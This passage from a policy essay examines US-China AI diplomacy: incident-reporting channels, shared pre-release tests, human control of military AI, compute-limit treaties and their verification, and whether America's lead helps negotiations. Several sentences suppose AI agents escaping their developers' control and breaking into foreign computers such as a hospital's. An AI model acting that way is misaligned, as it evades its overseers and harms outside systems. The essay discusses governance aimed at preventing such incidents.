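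If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might suspect the US government, and a quick explanation through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But explaining an accident doesn't slow the next training run. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

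The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem during the Cold War. They set up a hotline in 1963, but they did not promise to report specific events immediately, such as an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, until 1971. A similar agreement on AI could require a warning within hours whenever an agent escapes its developer's control and reaches foreign computers. The other government also has to answer the call. In February 2023, after America shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

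Bessent described a broader purpose in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in charge of them. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he has suggested later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists.

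Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI must not take major military action on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would be a real limit on the use of AI, but not on its development. It would also be extremely hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a human's approval looks the same as one that doesn't. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Xi's reported words were more general. He called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

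According to Taiwan's United Daily News, the governments then planned another session of the AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the summit, which came three days after Washington announced new limits on China's access to chips.

Trump's own position is unclear. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. In November he reportedly told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). He didn't say which regulations. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

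### From warnings to limits

A rule on testing before release would be a modest next step. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November, proposes that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. China already examines chatbots before release, and American developers are supposed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The governments could build on these checks by agreeing on the same tests for dangers such as biological weapons and escape. They would need to share enough evidence that each developer had run the tests, but not the models themselves. The tests wouldn't cover models that a company used only internally.

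A mutual slowdown would need stricter limits. *AI 2040* proposes a verified slowdown, and Amodei also wants democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian states. The waiting period he proposes for American companies would be hard to check abroad, because inspectors would have to know whether thousands of copies of a new model were helping to build its successor. A limit on the size of training runs would be cruder but much easier to verify, because inspectors can observe chips and electricity use.

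Researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty in 2025 that takes this approach much further. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the computing threshold in China's draft export rules, and would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored site. The hardware limit is so low because even 16 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about five years, while 10,000 could do it in three days. A low training limit makes the treaty safer if everyone complies, but far more intrusive to enforce, because enforcement requires finding much smaller sites.

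Some prominent Chinese scientists favour limits that foreigners could check. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton and other Western researchers in calling for verifiable global red lines for AI. The Chinese government hasn't gone that far. Yeni Şafak reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue with America an "important pathway" but said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. A UN process would give other countries a say, including those with no AI industry to protect, but it would probably be slower than a deal between the two governments whose developers matter most.

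Chinese experts also want Washington to stop restricting their country's technology. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that America needed to take concrete steps to deal with the problems caused by its latest chip rules. Washington might be able to get inspections in return for relaxing those rules. China's refusal of the H200 suggests that it wouldn't give up much for older chips, though it might give up more for newer ones.

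### Should America wait for a bigger lead?

Anthropic thinks a large American lead would improve the terms of any agreement with China. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined democracies gaining a clear advantage in AI and then offering to share the benefits with countries that stopped competing. China would have less to give up by leaving the race if it expected to lose. The leading country can also slow down without falling behind while inspectors set up their equipment, and it has more time to respond if the other side cheats.

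Critics reply that a country has no reason to sign an agreement with a rival that is trying to dominate it. The physicist Max Tegmark made this case against Amodei's essay in 2024. He argued that the plan would start a race nobody could win, because nobody knows how to control the result. China also couldn't be sure that an even stronger America would keep its promises.

One example can illustrate both arguments. Suppose an agreement is worth 0.5 to China if America keeps it and nothing if America doesn't. With a small American lead, racing is worth 0.2 to China, so China should sign if it sees at least a 40 percent chance that America will keep the agreement. A large lead cuts the value of racing to 0.1, so a 20 percent chance is enough, which is Anthropic's point. But if the larger lead also reduces the chance that America keeps the agreement from 60 to 15 percent, the agreement is worth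 only 0.075 to China, and China will refuse. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a lead helps in negotiations only if the leader can still make a believable promise.

The Cold War offers evidence for both sides. In 1946, when America alone had nuclear weapons, it offered to put them under international control, but only after a system of inspections was in place. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But America got the 1987 missile treaty after putting new missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks in protest, then returned and gave up more than twice as many missiles as America.

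The missiles America had put in Europe were useful in a trade because it could offer to destroy them. A lead in AI is harder to trade away, because no one can remove what American researchers have learned. Washington could instead let Chinese inspectors into American data centres or seal some of its chips, which would make its promises easier to believe whatever the size of its lead. Anthropic's argument doesn't require waiting to develop the equipment for this. Waiting would make the inspectors' job harder, because factories produce more unregistered chips every month.
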